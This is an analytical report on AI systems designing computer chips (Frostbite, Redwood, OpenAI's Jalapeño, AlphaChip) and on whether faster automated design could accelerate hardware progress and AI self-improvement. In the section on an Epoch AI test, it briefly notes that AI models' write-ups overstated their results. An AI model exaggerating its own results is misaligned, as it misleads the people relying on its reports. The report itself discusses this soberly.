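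### From a better design to more computing

Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading AI model takes about three months, which is the main delay in the software feedback loop. For chip technology, they allow months to bring a new design or process into factories, then "many months" to make a stock of new chips, and years to build new factories.

A new architecture on an existing node avoids the first of the two chip delays but still faces the second, which is estimated at many months. OpenAI plans to take 13 months to get its Jalapeño chip from tape-out to first use, which fits that estimate, and it will need longer to produce the chip in large numbers.

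Davidson and colleagues' estimate of months is too short for parts of chip technology. As they acknowledge, improvements at toolmakers such as ASML take longer because they often require new factories. A chip manufacturer also has to develop a process that uses the improved machines. A new 2 nm factory costs about $28 billion, so manufacturers will not rebuild one for every improvement.

Even after production starts, a better design raises the world's computing capacity gradually. Suppose the accelerators already in use equal two years of current production, and manufacturers switch all production to a design that is twice as fast. After six months, total capacity equals 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 years of current production, compared with 2.5 if they had kept making the old chip. That is a gain of 20%, which grows to 33% after a year and 50% after two. The gain reaches 100% only once the old chips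 have gone out of use.

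## What have AI systems achieved in chip design so far?

AI systems have improved circuits and layouts in chips that companies have manufactured, mostly by 3% to 15%. They have also designed complete processors with much larger estimated advantages, but nobody has manufactured those yet. In nearly every case, people chose the architecture and the AI worked out the details. The main exception is a processor called Frostbite, which exists only in simulation.

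### Complete processors in simulation

An AI agent from the startup Verkor took a simple processor from a written specification to a finished layout in 12 hours, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. The processor, VerCore, has a clock speed of 1.48 GHz and scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a benchmark for small processors. The agent was following a well-known pattern, since VerCore starts at most one instruction per clock cycle and uses RISC-V, an open instruction set (the commands a processor understands). *CHIA* (2026) cites a later Verkor paper in which the agent built an AI inference accelerator in 80 hours.

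Designing a processor with AI no longer takes a company. Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes taking a small RISC-V processor to a finished layout with one workstation and a consumer subscription to a publicly available model. The design reached 1.55 GHz on ASAP7, an academic model of a 7 nm process that no factory runs. On a real but old 130 nm process, the target was 100 MHz.

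Cognichip sells similar automation to chip companies. In September 2026 it launched Artificial Chip Intelligence, a set of models for chip design. Its chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, says the company has assembled over ten million training samples, some of them synthetic. He explains in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that the system writes the code for several possible designs, estimates their speed, power and area, and checks that they work. Engineers set the requirements and choose among the results. The company promises to cut design times from months to days, but a before-and-after comparison on a named chip would be much better evidence than a vendor's claim.

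In November 2026, the Palo Alto startup Architect Labs announced a more ambitious project, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. The company says its agents started with no architecture. They read research papers, compared ideas in simple Python models and chose interaction nets, a way of representing programs that dates from 1990.

An interaction net is a graph, and a program runs by replacing pairs of connected nodes with new ones. These pairs never overlap, so a chip can replace them in any order, or all at once, and get the same answer. The net therefore makes explicit which work can be done in parallel, while an ordinary processor needs complicated circuits to find it. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) gives the example of placing five queens on a small chessboard. The search takes 3,183 replacements, but the longest chain of dependent ones is 262 steps, so about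 12 can run at a time on average.

People set the goal by supplying 25 test programs of five types. The agents could use ten to tune the design, and Architect Labs kept the other 15 for the final evaluation.

| Type of program | Used for tuning | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent pieces | 3, such as matrix multiplication | 3, such as image convolution |
| Rounds of parallel work | 2, such as the Fourier transform | 5, such as finite element analysis |
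| Long sequential chains | 2, such as SHA-256 hashing | 2, such as Huffman decoding |
| Branches that depend on the data | 1, parsing JSON files | 2, such as LZ4 decompression |
| Recursion | 2, such as mergesort | 3, such as quicksort |

A cluster of four Frostbite tiles achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) breaks this down into 6.02 times on the ten programs used for tuning and 3.83 times on the other 15. The overall figure matches a geometric mean of the two groups. The lower figure is the better guide because the agents could have fitted the design to the first ten programs. About three-quarters of the gain, measured in doublings, carried over to programs the agents had not seen.

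The held-out programs are fairly similar to the tuning programs, though. For example, one set includes quicksort and the other mergesort, which both sort data. Architect Labs also shrank the Fourier transform and two other programs to 1/64 of their usual benchmark size to make exploration practical. Small problems may favour Frostbite, because much of its expected saving comes from keeping data in small memories next to the circuits that use it.

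The conventional core is also a weak baseline. Architect Labs calls it a modern, silicon-proven design but does not name it. TechSpot describes it as a simple core that executes instructions in order, like those that handle background tasks in phones. All of Frostbite's power figures come from models. Frostbite can't run existing x86 or Arm software, and its programs have to be written in Vine, a language from the startup Tendrils Compute.

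The agents turned interaction nets into an instruction set, a compiler and a chip layout. They did not invent interaction nets, and Architect Labs itself recommends an essay by Tendrils on why the idea suits hardware. The agents also added features that nobody had requested. For example, idle tiles take work from busy neighbours and power down when there is none to take. The agents' early judgement was poor, and the team deleted their first specification, which ran to 141 pages, after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. The agents produced the later design by proposing changes in parallel and testing each one against a fast software model of the chip.

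### An accelerator on an FPGA

Three months before Frostbite, Architect Labs announced an AI accelerator called Redwood, meant for robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company's AI system then produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the hardware description code, the tests, the firmware and the programs that run AI models on the chip. The AI system's contribution was implementation, and the company later said Redwood showed what its systems could do "given an architecture".

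Redwood runs on an FPGA at 250 MHz. A low-power version runs language models with several billion parameters, including versions of Llama and Qwen. This is stronger evidence that the design works than a simulation would be, because running a language model tests the hardware, firmware and software together. Architect Labs says the first version of the code to reach the FPGA contained no bugs. Its tests covered at least 95% of the code and of the planned test cases in every block, but that doesn't rule out faults that arise only when blocks interact.

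The comparison with NVIDIA is much weaker evidence. According to the abstract of *Redwood* (2026), the chip would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of a Jetson Orin Nano, NVIDIA's small computer for robots, at 1.9 times lower power, making it about 3.4 times as efficient. This compares measurements of the Jetson with a projection of how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it on an 8 nm process. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, also calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Architect Labs calibrated the projection with measurements from the FPGA, but power and clock speed remain estimates, as in any emulation.

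Choosing 8 nm makes the comparison more informative because the Jetson uses the same class of process, so any real advantage would come from design. Part of that advantage would be the usual benefit of specialisation, since Redwood is built to answer one request at a time at low power and the Jetson is a more general product. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, also notes that NVIDIA has announced a successor for the first half of 2027 that will use 40% less power than the current Jetson Orin Nano Super at equal performance. If Redwood's baseline was about as efficient as the Super, the successor would cut the projected advantage from 3.4 times to about 2.

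Redwood's turnaround time may matter more than its efficiency. Architect Labs says it can change the specification and have regenerated, retested hardware running on the FPGA within 48 hours. That excludes tests of the whole chip, which have to wait for commercial design software to finish running. In *AI+HW 2035*, a roadmap by researchers from universities and chip companies, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) complain that AI models change over months and hardware over years. A 48-hour cycle would let architects try many more ideas before tape-out, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for the factory afterwards.

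According to the abstract, Qwen, running on Redwood, also helped design the next version of Redwood. The abstract calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement but does not quantify Qwen's contribution.

### Manufactured chips

The earliest complete AI-designed processors to be manufactured were very simple. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Chinese institutions had an AI system design a 32-bit RISC-V processor in five hours. The manufactured chip ran in a small computer and performed about as well as an Intel i486, a processor from 1989, according to Halfacree, in *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design*. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a 2026 project in which one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents to design a small neural network chip and produce mathematical proofs about its behavior.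 The project reached tape-out in five weeks, with the design submitted to a shared manufacturing run.

OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, is the most important case because AI contributed to a large accelerator made on a leading manufacturing process, and engineers have measured the result. OpenAI's engineers did the core design, using the company's models for parts of it, and Broadcom helped, particularly with connectivity. When OpenAI announced the chip in June 2026, Tom's Hardware said it was unclear how much the engineers had used AI.

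In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November, OpenAI gave more detail. The team began using GPT-4o in early 2025 to redesign arithmetic circuits. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026) lists the main results:

| Circuit | Reduction in area | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier design | about 15% | takes one clock cycle instead of two |
| One adder design | about 15% | still takes two clock cycles |
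| Whole vector unit | about 13% | – |
| Whole matrix unit | about 10% | – |

These figures are for the area of the logic gates. OpenAI says tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported OpenAI's figure for the vector unit as 8%. The company may have measured it differently or counted more changes later.

A matrix unit that is 10% smaller leaves room for about 11% more matrix units in the same space. The effect on the whole chip is smaller because memory and wiring also take up area. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems. Smaller arithmetic circuits can explain only a little of that difference. Jalapeño's human-designed architecture and its newer memory and manufacturing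 process probably explain much more. The comparison used the chips' rated power, not measured power.

AI seems to have produced larger gains in programming Jalapeño than in designing its circuits. OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of its GPT-OSS models ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by its own experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput at some settings more than double in less than two weeks. Agents can test such improvements immediately, on the chip itself or on a simulator that OpenAI says is accurate to within 5%. The improvements need no new silicon and benefit every chip already installed. They may also be easier to find than on an older chip, because Jalapeño's software was written from scratch.

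OpenAI has since applied its models to AMD's designs, which human engineers had already heavily optimised. The models rewrote hardware description code, improving a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. OpenAI says this was about a year's worth of normal progress in less than five months. AMD included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture and has put others into design files for later versions. Gains on blocks of its next flagship CPU were below 10%.

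The AMD results are better evidence that AI can add to what skilled engineers achieve than Redwood's projection is, because AMD decided to put the changes in its own products. But "up to 14%" is the best result, not the average, and it applies to individual blocks. The models improved designs that AMD's architects had already chosen.

### Layouts and circuits in Google's TPUs

Google has the longest record of putting AI-generated designs into products. Its AlphaChip system arranges the parts of a chip. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described how it places macros, which are large blocks such as memories, one at a time on a grid. Other software then fits the small logic gates around them. AlphaChip's reward for the finished layout is

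reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

where congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ set the importance of each. The system learns from many attempts, including attempts at earlier chips. Google's team reported that it could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers, who needed months. People still supplied the architecture and every circuit.

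Other researchers questioned whether AlphaChip beat the best existing software. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reported that an open version of the method usually did worse on public designs than a commercial layout tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Igor Markov, who worked for the chip design software vendor Synopsys, argued in a 2024 article that Google had used weak baselines and left out details that others would need to repeat the work.

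*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, pointed out that Cheng and colleagues had not trained the system on earlier chips, although learning from experience was the main point of the method. The test had also used far less computing power than the original work, stopped training too early and relied on older process nodes. These are serious objections, but outsiders could not repeat the original comparison either, because Google's chip designs are secret and they could not train on them.

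Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) says AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the sixth-generation chip, Trillium. Its layouts had 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% less wire, respectively, than those of Google's engineers. Google would have had little reason to keep using a tool that made its chips worse, but its engineers could have found AlphaChip useful even if a well-tuned conventional program would have done as well. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says AlphaChip shaped four generations of TPUs, but Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, which Goldie and Mirhoseini went on to found. Shorter wires save energy and time, but a 6% reduction in a block's wiring improves the whole chip by much less than a new number format would.

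AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, changed the design of a circuit. A language model proposes edits to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for more edits. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found unnecessary bits in an already optimised arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. TPU engineers checked that the simpler circuit still worked, and Google planned to include it in an upcoming TPU. But the software that later turns the circuit's code into logic gates independently found the same saving, so the change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

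### A test of inventing something new

AI systems have done best when they could start from a working design and measure each change automatically. For example, software can check whether a multiplier gives the right answers and calculate its area in minutes. Number formats are harder to study this way because the research depends on long training runs.

Epoch AI ran a related test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It gave AI models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

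The models failed because they did not come up with good enough ideas, or did not recognise and develop them, within the budget. Manufacturing delays played no part, since the experiments ran entirely on computers. The failure is therefore a problem for the argument that design will speed up first because it needs fewer physical trials. The problem is smaller for tasks like shrinking a multiplier than for inventing the next tensor core or a stable way to train in 2 bits.

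The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Chip engineers have good tools for catching a circuit that gives wrong answers, but an exaggerated estimate of a new architecture's speed is harder to catch before the chip exists. Frostbite's agents made that kind of mistake in their first specification and found it only when they tried to build the circuits.

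## How much could automated researchers speed up design-side gains?

If AI made design work ten times as fast, new chip designs would probably reach customers 1.5 to 4 times as often, because manufacturing and testing would take up most of the remaining time. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how much improvement each further increase in research effort produces. The best-known estimate of this is encouraging for chip technology as a whole, but its data leave out most of the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

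### The returns parameter

The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort includes all the work done so far, because new research builds on old. If doubling cumulative effort makes chips eight times as fast, performance has doubled three times, so *r* is 3.

The value of *r* matters more once AI does the research, because better chips can run more AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If *r* is 1, chips become twice as fast with each doubling of effort and can run twice as many researchers, so the next doubling takes the same time as the last. If *r* is above 1, the number of researchers more than doubles, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

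In the simplest model, AI does all the research, running on a fixed number of chips, and better designs reach those chips immediately. Each doubling of performance then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes 24 months.

| *r* | First doubling (months) | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 17 | 12 |
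| 4 | 24 | 14 | 8 |

### The estimate for chip technology

Davidson and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 4 for chip technology, which includes both design and process research. They start from a figure of about 5 in Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report*, which divides the growth rate of computing performance per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative spending on semiconductor research. For GPUs from 2006 to 2022, these continuous growth rates were 28% a year (doubling every 2.5 years) and 5.4% a year, so *r* was 5.2. The same calculation for computing hardware in general gave 7.1 for 1970–2008 and 4.3 for 2008–2018, so returns seem to have fallen.

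A value this high is consistent with the economists Bloom and Jones's finding that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 22 times over roughly 45 years. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, even though ideas became harder to find.

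Davidson and colleagues then make three adjustments:

1. **Cognitive labour.** AI can multiply the thinking in chip research more easily than the wafers and equipment. They assume that cognitive labour makes up 60% of the inputs, which reduces *r* from 5 to 3.
2. **Extra capability.** Better chips can run more AI researchers, and developers can also use them to train more capable ones. Davidson estimated that doubling the size of a training run doubles the value of each operation the finished model performs once or twice over. Using the lower figure, doubling chip performance doubles research output twice, so *r* rises from 3 to 6.
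3. **Falling returns.** Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so they reduce *r* to about 4.

The research note lowers its estimate of *r* further, by an unspecified amount, because some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but its estimate remains comfortably above 1. It gives about a 65% chance that the chip technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, assuming that AI has fully automated the cognitive work and that human constraints such as regulation do not get in the way. The note is described as rough, and the 60% is an assumption, not a measurement.

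### Which number format the data used

The GPU figure of 28% a year comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI measured all of them in FP32, so the estimate of *r* excludes the gain from switching to shorter formats. It also excludes the gain from tensor cores, which did not speed up ordinary FP32 arithmetic.

Epoch AI found that 16-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years across the 91 GPUs with data, which was not significantly different from the 2.5 years for FP32. But this comparison probably used general-purpose units too, because tensor cores would have produced a much larger jump. A 2019 analysis by Bergal found a doubling time of 1.8 years for a faster type of 16-bit operation, compared with 4.4 years for FP32. Epoch AI doubted that result because it used only nine data points.

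Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) reasonably uses FP32 to compare old and new chips consistently, but FP32 is a poor measure of the returns to AI chip design because it leaves out the changes that contributed most. Data on peak performance also leave out gains in delivered throughput. For example, *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* attributes such gains to NVIDIA's use of different GPUs for the memory-intensive and compute-intensive parts of a workload.

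A newer analysis, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, does include tensor cores. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so halving the bits counts as an improvement only if throughput more than doubles. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. This equals a continuous growth rate of 40% a year, well above the 28% used in the original estimate.

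Dividing 40% by the same 5.4% growth in research effort would raise *r* to 7.4. This probably overstates the returns, because spending on AI chip design has grown much faster than spending on semiconductor research as a whole.

### Separate estimates for design and process research

Davidson acknowledges this problem in his report. He used the whole semiconductor industry's research budget, about $70 billion a year, but notes that research on designing AI chips is probably more relevant over short periods, when designers are adapting existing process nodes. He thought spending on that research had probably grown faster. NVIDIA's research spending, for example, grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021.

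That figure allows a rough estimate of *r* for design alone. The low estimate uses the growth in 16-bit performance per dollar of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs, which was 41% a year, or 34% as a continuous rate. If design produced half of that growth, *r* is 17% / 14% = 1.2. The high estimate uses Dally's thousandfold gain over ten years, a continuous rate of 69%, and attributes 87% of it to design, so *r* is 60% / 14% = 4.3. The high estimate is biased upward because it counts structured sparsity at its full peak value and ignores the rising price of chips.

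The next table applies Davidson and colleagues' adjustments to both figures. It assumes that cognitive labour makes up 90% of design inputs, because design needs fewer wafers and less equipment than process research.

| | All chip technology | Design, low estimate | Design, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past value of *r* | 5 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Cognitive labour only | 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| With extra capability | 6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
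| After allowing for falling returns | 4 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

These estimates have large errors because NVIDIA's research budget also pays for software and graphics, and its designs draw on ideas from universities and other companies. But the estimates show that design's larger share of cognitive labour matters less than how fast the spending grew. If process research produced the other half of the 34% while effort grew 5.4% a year, its past *r* was about 3.2, well above the low estimate for design. So design may have a shorter cycle than process research but not better returns.

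Excluding one-time gains could also bring the low estimate below 1. Designers can introduce tensor cores or remove 64-bit hardware only once. If half of design's past gains were of this kind and nothing replaces them, the low estimate would fall from 1.5 to about 0.7, and design alone would not sustain acceleration. The high estimate would fall to 2.6, still well above 1.

Design has the advantage of starting from a smaller research effort. NVIDIA spent about $4 billion on research in 2021, compared with the industry's $70 billion. AI labour worth another $70 billion a year would double the industry's research effort but increase an effort the size of NVIDIA's more than 18-fold. Some of this labour would be wasted, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. Even so, a given amount of AI labour could produce many more doublings of effort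 in design than in the industry as a whole.

Design can also contribute to accelerating progress without an *r* above 1. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding the *r* values of all active feedback loops. They put *r* for software at around 1, so even a weak chip design loop could take the total above 1. They estimate a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would produce acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

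That result comes from a simple simulation, and real chips take time to manufacture. A minimum manufacturing time rules out a singularity in Forethought's model. If each cycle of the feedback loop also improves performance by a fixed percentage, growth eventually becomes a fast but steady exponential. How quickly chips would improve therefore depends on the length of the cycle as well as on *r*.

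### A worked design cycle

Suppose a new accelerator takes 12 months to design and another 6 months to fabricate and get running. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, those 12 months become 1.2, and the cycle falls from 18 months to 7.2. New designs then arrive 2.5 times as often. Even if design took no time, the cycle would still last 6 months, so the speedup could not exceed 3x.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row except the last makes one change to the example. The last row uses OpenAI's planned schedule for Jalapeño. The "limit" column shows the speedup if the accelerated work took no time.

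| Assumption | Old cycle (months) | New cycle (months) | Speedup | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of design, 6 of fabrication and bring-up | 18 | 7.2 | 2.5× | 3× |
| Fabrication takes 50 days instead of 120 | 18 | 4.9 | 3.7× | 4.9× |
| 3 months of the design time are training trials that AI can't shorten | 18 | 9.9 | 1.8× | 2× |
| The chip needs a second version, adding 6 months | 24 | 13.2 | 1.8× | 2× |
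| 9 months before tape-out and 13 from tape-out to first use | 22 | 13.9 | 1.6× | 1.7× |

The Jalapeño row is somewhat pessimistic because AI could also speed up some of the work after tape-out, such as adapting software. But it suggests that the example's 6 months for fabrication and bring-up is optimistic for a company's first chip. The row for a second version may be more typical, because few custom chips work well enough the first time.

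### Why the effect could be larger

The calculation assumes that each generation is as large an improvement as before, and AI could increase that improvement. Forethought gives a formula that combines the two effects:

doubling time = cycle time / log₂(improvement per cycle)

If each generation doubles performance, shortening the cycle from 18 months to 7.2 months cuts the doubling time to 7.2 months too. If the AI designers also find enough good ideas to triple performance in each generation, the doubling time falls to 4.5 months. Performance then doubles four times as fast as it did with the 18-month cycle, even though the cycle itself can never become more than three times as fast.

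A company could also use some of the time saved to produce a better design. Six months of work at ten times the speed equals five years at the old pace, and the full cycle would take 12 months. To double performance as often as the 7.2-month cycle does, each generation would have to be 3.2 times as fast as the last. Whether the extra work could achieve this depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

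The other major assumption is that engineers finish one chip before they start the next. In practice, chip companies work on several generations at once. If a company started a new design every 3 months, it could release a new chip every 3 months, even though each one took 7.2 months. Fabrication would delay every improvement by 6 months without reducing the number of improvements per year, so the 3× limit would not apply.

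Overlapping works best when designers can learn most of what they need from simulators. A team that starts before the previous chip comes back from the factory may repeat faults that the simulators missed. Each additional design also needs its own masks, engineers to test it and a share of the factory's capacity. Still, AI could make overlapping more attractive by reducing the cost of each design team.

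Fabrication could also get faster. The table uses Rapidus's target of 50 days, and its target of 15 days for urgent orders would raise the speedup to nearly 5×. Manufacturers would have a strong reason to offer this faster service if customers could finish a design in five weeks. Prioritizing a few test wafers would also be much easier than speeding up production of millions of chips.

### Why the effect could be smaller

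Computing power may limit design research even where wafers do not. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI research depends on compute to run experiments. Research on number formats is especially dependent because it needs long training runs, which would compete for chips with the AI designers. A company might reasonably give priority to software experiments, which can improve models on chips already installed, over research on a format that it could not use at full speed until its next chip.

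Frequent new designs also require more software work, because each major change to a chip needs new compilers and libraries. A design with twice the peak throughput is worth little if the software can't use it. This constraint should ease as AI gets better at programming, since the AI systems that designed a chip could start writing its software before the factory finished making it. OpenAI's experience with Jalapeño suggests that AI is already good at this kind of work.

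Customers may be reluctant to switch to new chips, but recent sales suggest that this depends on who makes them. In Epoch AI's data, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rose from 20% of AI chip spending in late 2024 to 60% two quarters later. Buyers evidently switch quickly when the new chip runs their existing software.

Moving to another company's chip is harder. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300 but accounted for less than 3% of spending. This is weak evidence that buyers are reluctant to switch, because Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not at a market price, and Google had barely begun selling TPUs to other companies. Still, it suggests that AI-designed chips would spread faster through NVIDIA's existing product line than through a new company's.

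### The effect on AI chips as a whole

Faster design would speed up only part of the improvement in AI chips. If design produces half of the doublings in performance and speeds up 2.5-fold, while the rest continue at the old pace, total progress becomes 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 1.75 times as fast. With Dally's figure of 87% for design, it becomes 2.3 times as fast. Both results assume that designers can keep finding equally large improvements when more generations share the same process node and type of memory.

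The effect on AI research would take even longer to arrive, because volume production takes time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months, based on how quickly NVIDIA's AI chip revenue has doubled. Adding those 12 months to the example makes the feedback loop 30 months before automation and 19.2 months after, a speedup of less than 1.6×. An AI company could shorten the wait by giving its own researchers the first chips off the production line.

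## How much room for design-side gains is left?

Known kinds of design changes could probably raise an AI chip's useful output by a further factor of 2 to 13, with memory as the nearest limit.

### Memory is falling behind

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit throughput of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth has doubled only every 3.4 years and their memory size every 3.3 years. The number of operations a GPU can perform for each byte it reads grew 32.5% a year, doubling about every two and a half years.

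Part of the growth in bandwidth was a one-time jump. When NVIDIA switched to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2016, its highest bandwidth rose from 333 billion bytes per second to 732 billion. HBM has since improved at a pace similar to the longer trend. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists the bandwidth of an HBM stack as 128 billion bytes per second in 2013 and 2,048 billion in 2026, a doubling every 3.25 years.

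Memory makers don't expect to close the gap soon. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, a Micron engineer said that AI computing performance was rising about threefold every two years while HBM bandwidth was less than doubling (황, 2026, *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM"*).

HBM is also getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, report that its price per unit of capacity and per unit of bandwidth rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make. Ordinary memory became cheaper over roughly the same period, until a surge in demand raised all memory prices in 2026.

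### Writing one token at a time

Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, and runs on a single H100 for a single user. The weights take up 70 GB. To write each token, the chip must read all of them from off-chip memory at 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which takes

70 × 10⁹ / (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.0209 seconds

or 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. At the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,980 trillion operations per second, that is 0.07 milliseconds. The tensor cores are therefore busy for about 0.3% of the time.

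The next table shows how various changes would affect this example, assuming that the chip reads and computes at the same time. The slower of the two therefore determines the overall speed.

| Change | Reading weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 0.07 | 48 |
| Tensor cores 10 times as fast | 20.9 | 0.007 | 48 |
| 4-bit weights | 10.4 | 0.07 | 96 |
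| Twice the memory bandwidth | 10.4 | 0.07 | 96 |
| 32 users at once | 20.9 | 2.3 | 1,530 in total |
| 295 users at once | 20.9 | 20.9 | 14,100 in total |

Serving many users together, called batching, lets the chip read each weight once for the whole group. With 295 users, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic would take equally long, and faster tensor cores would start to help again.

In practice, a chip may never reach that balance, because attention also needs a KV cache, which stores numbers about every earlier token in the conversation. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache the chip must read per user. In this example, each extra user adds 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic, and the chip can read about a quarter of a gigabyte in that time. If each cache is larger than that, each extra user adds more reading time than arithmetic time, and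 memory remains the bottleneck at any batch size.

Caches are often much larger than a quarter of a gigabyte. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate that the cache for one user of Llama 3 405B takes 15.75 GB for a conversation of about 64,000 tokens. An H100 would need 4.7 milliseconds to read it, but less than 1 millisecond for the arithmetic on one token.

Davies and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, modelled the best performance that various chips could achieve when generating text. With small batches, the tensor cores were busy at most 1% of the time. With 32 users, Llama 3 405B needed about 42 operations per byte and DeepSeek-V3 about 90, while NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPU must perform 758 operations per byte at 8-bit precision to reach its peak. Arithmetic was the bottleneck in a few cases, such as DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short conversations.

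The memory limit applies mainly to writing output, not to training or reading prompts. In simulations from *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), raising a chip's clock speed made it read prompts faster, but sped up writing only until memory bandwidth became the limit. But writing is a large part of the work. According to Davies and colleagues, DeepSeek uses ten times as many machines for writing as for reading prompts.

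### Memory improvements that designers can make

One option is to keep the weights on the chip. NVIDIA's Groq 3 chip has only 500 MB of on-chip memory but can read it at 150 trillion bytes per second, about 45 times the H100's off-chip bandwidth. The 70-billion-parameter model would need 140 of these chips. Working in parallel, they could read all the weights in 3.3 microseconds.

The chips would then spend most of their time exchanging results. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer of the model, at 1.5 microseconds each when more than 16 chips take part. For a model with 80 layers, the exchanges would take 360 microseconds per token, which limits speed to at most about 2,800 tokens per second. Real systems already reach similar speeds. NVIDIA reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second on Groq 3 chips running Gemma 4 31B,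 a Google model with 31 billion parameters.

On-chip memory is an expensive way to store a large model. Davies and colleagues estimated that chips relying on it alone were nearly ten times less cost-effective than chips with off-chip memory when users didn't need high speeds. Ma and Patterson point out that Groq and Cerebras, which had both relied on on-chip memory, later had to add external memory as language models grew.

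Another option is to split the work between the two kinds of chip. Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, compare how much arithmetic each chip must do per byte of data to stay fully busy. The Groq-based chip needs 8.2 operations per byte, against 758 for the Rubin GPU, so it suits the parts of text generation that do little arithmetic per byte. The GPU can keep the parts that need a lot of memory, such as attention over a long conversation.

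Their method produced 31–56% more tokens per joule than the best GPU-only arrangement on three recent models. They tested it on eight B200s, some of which they adjusted to imitate chips with fast on-chip memory, so the power savings are partly estimates. In a separate mathematical model of Rubin GPUs paired with Groq-based chips, one language model ran at 2.9 to 3.6 times the throughput of an earlier way of splitting the work, but nobody has measured that gain on the real hardware.

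Designers can also improve the base die at the bottom of an HBM stack. NVIDIA promises 30% more bandwidth and 15% less power from its custom base die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth*. A 30% gain equals about 15 months of progress at the historical rate.

### Memory improvements that need new processes

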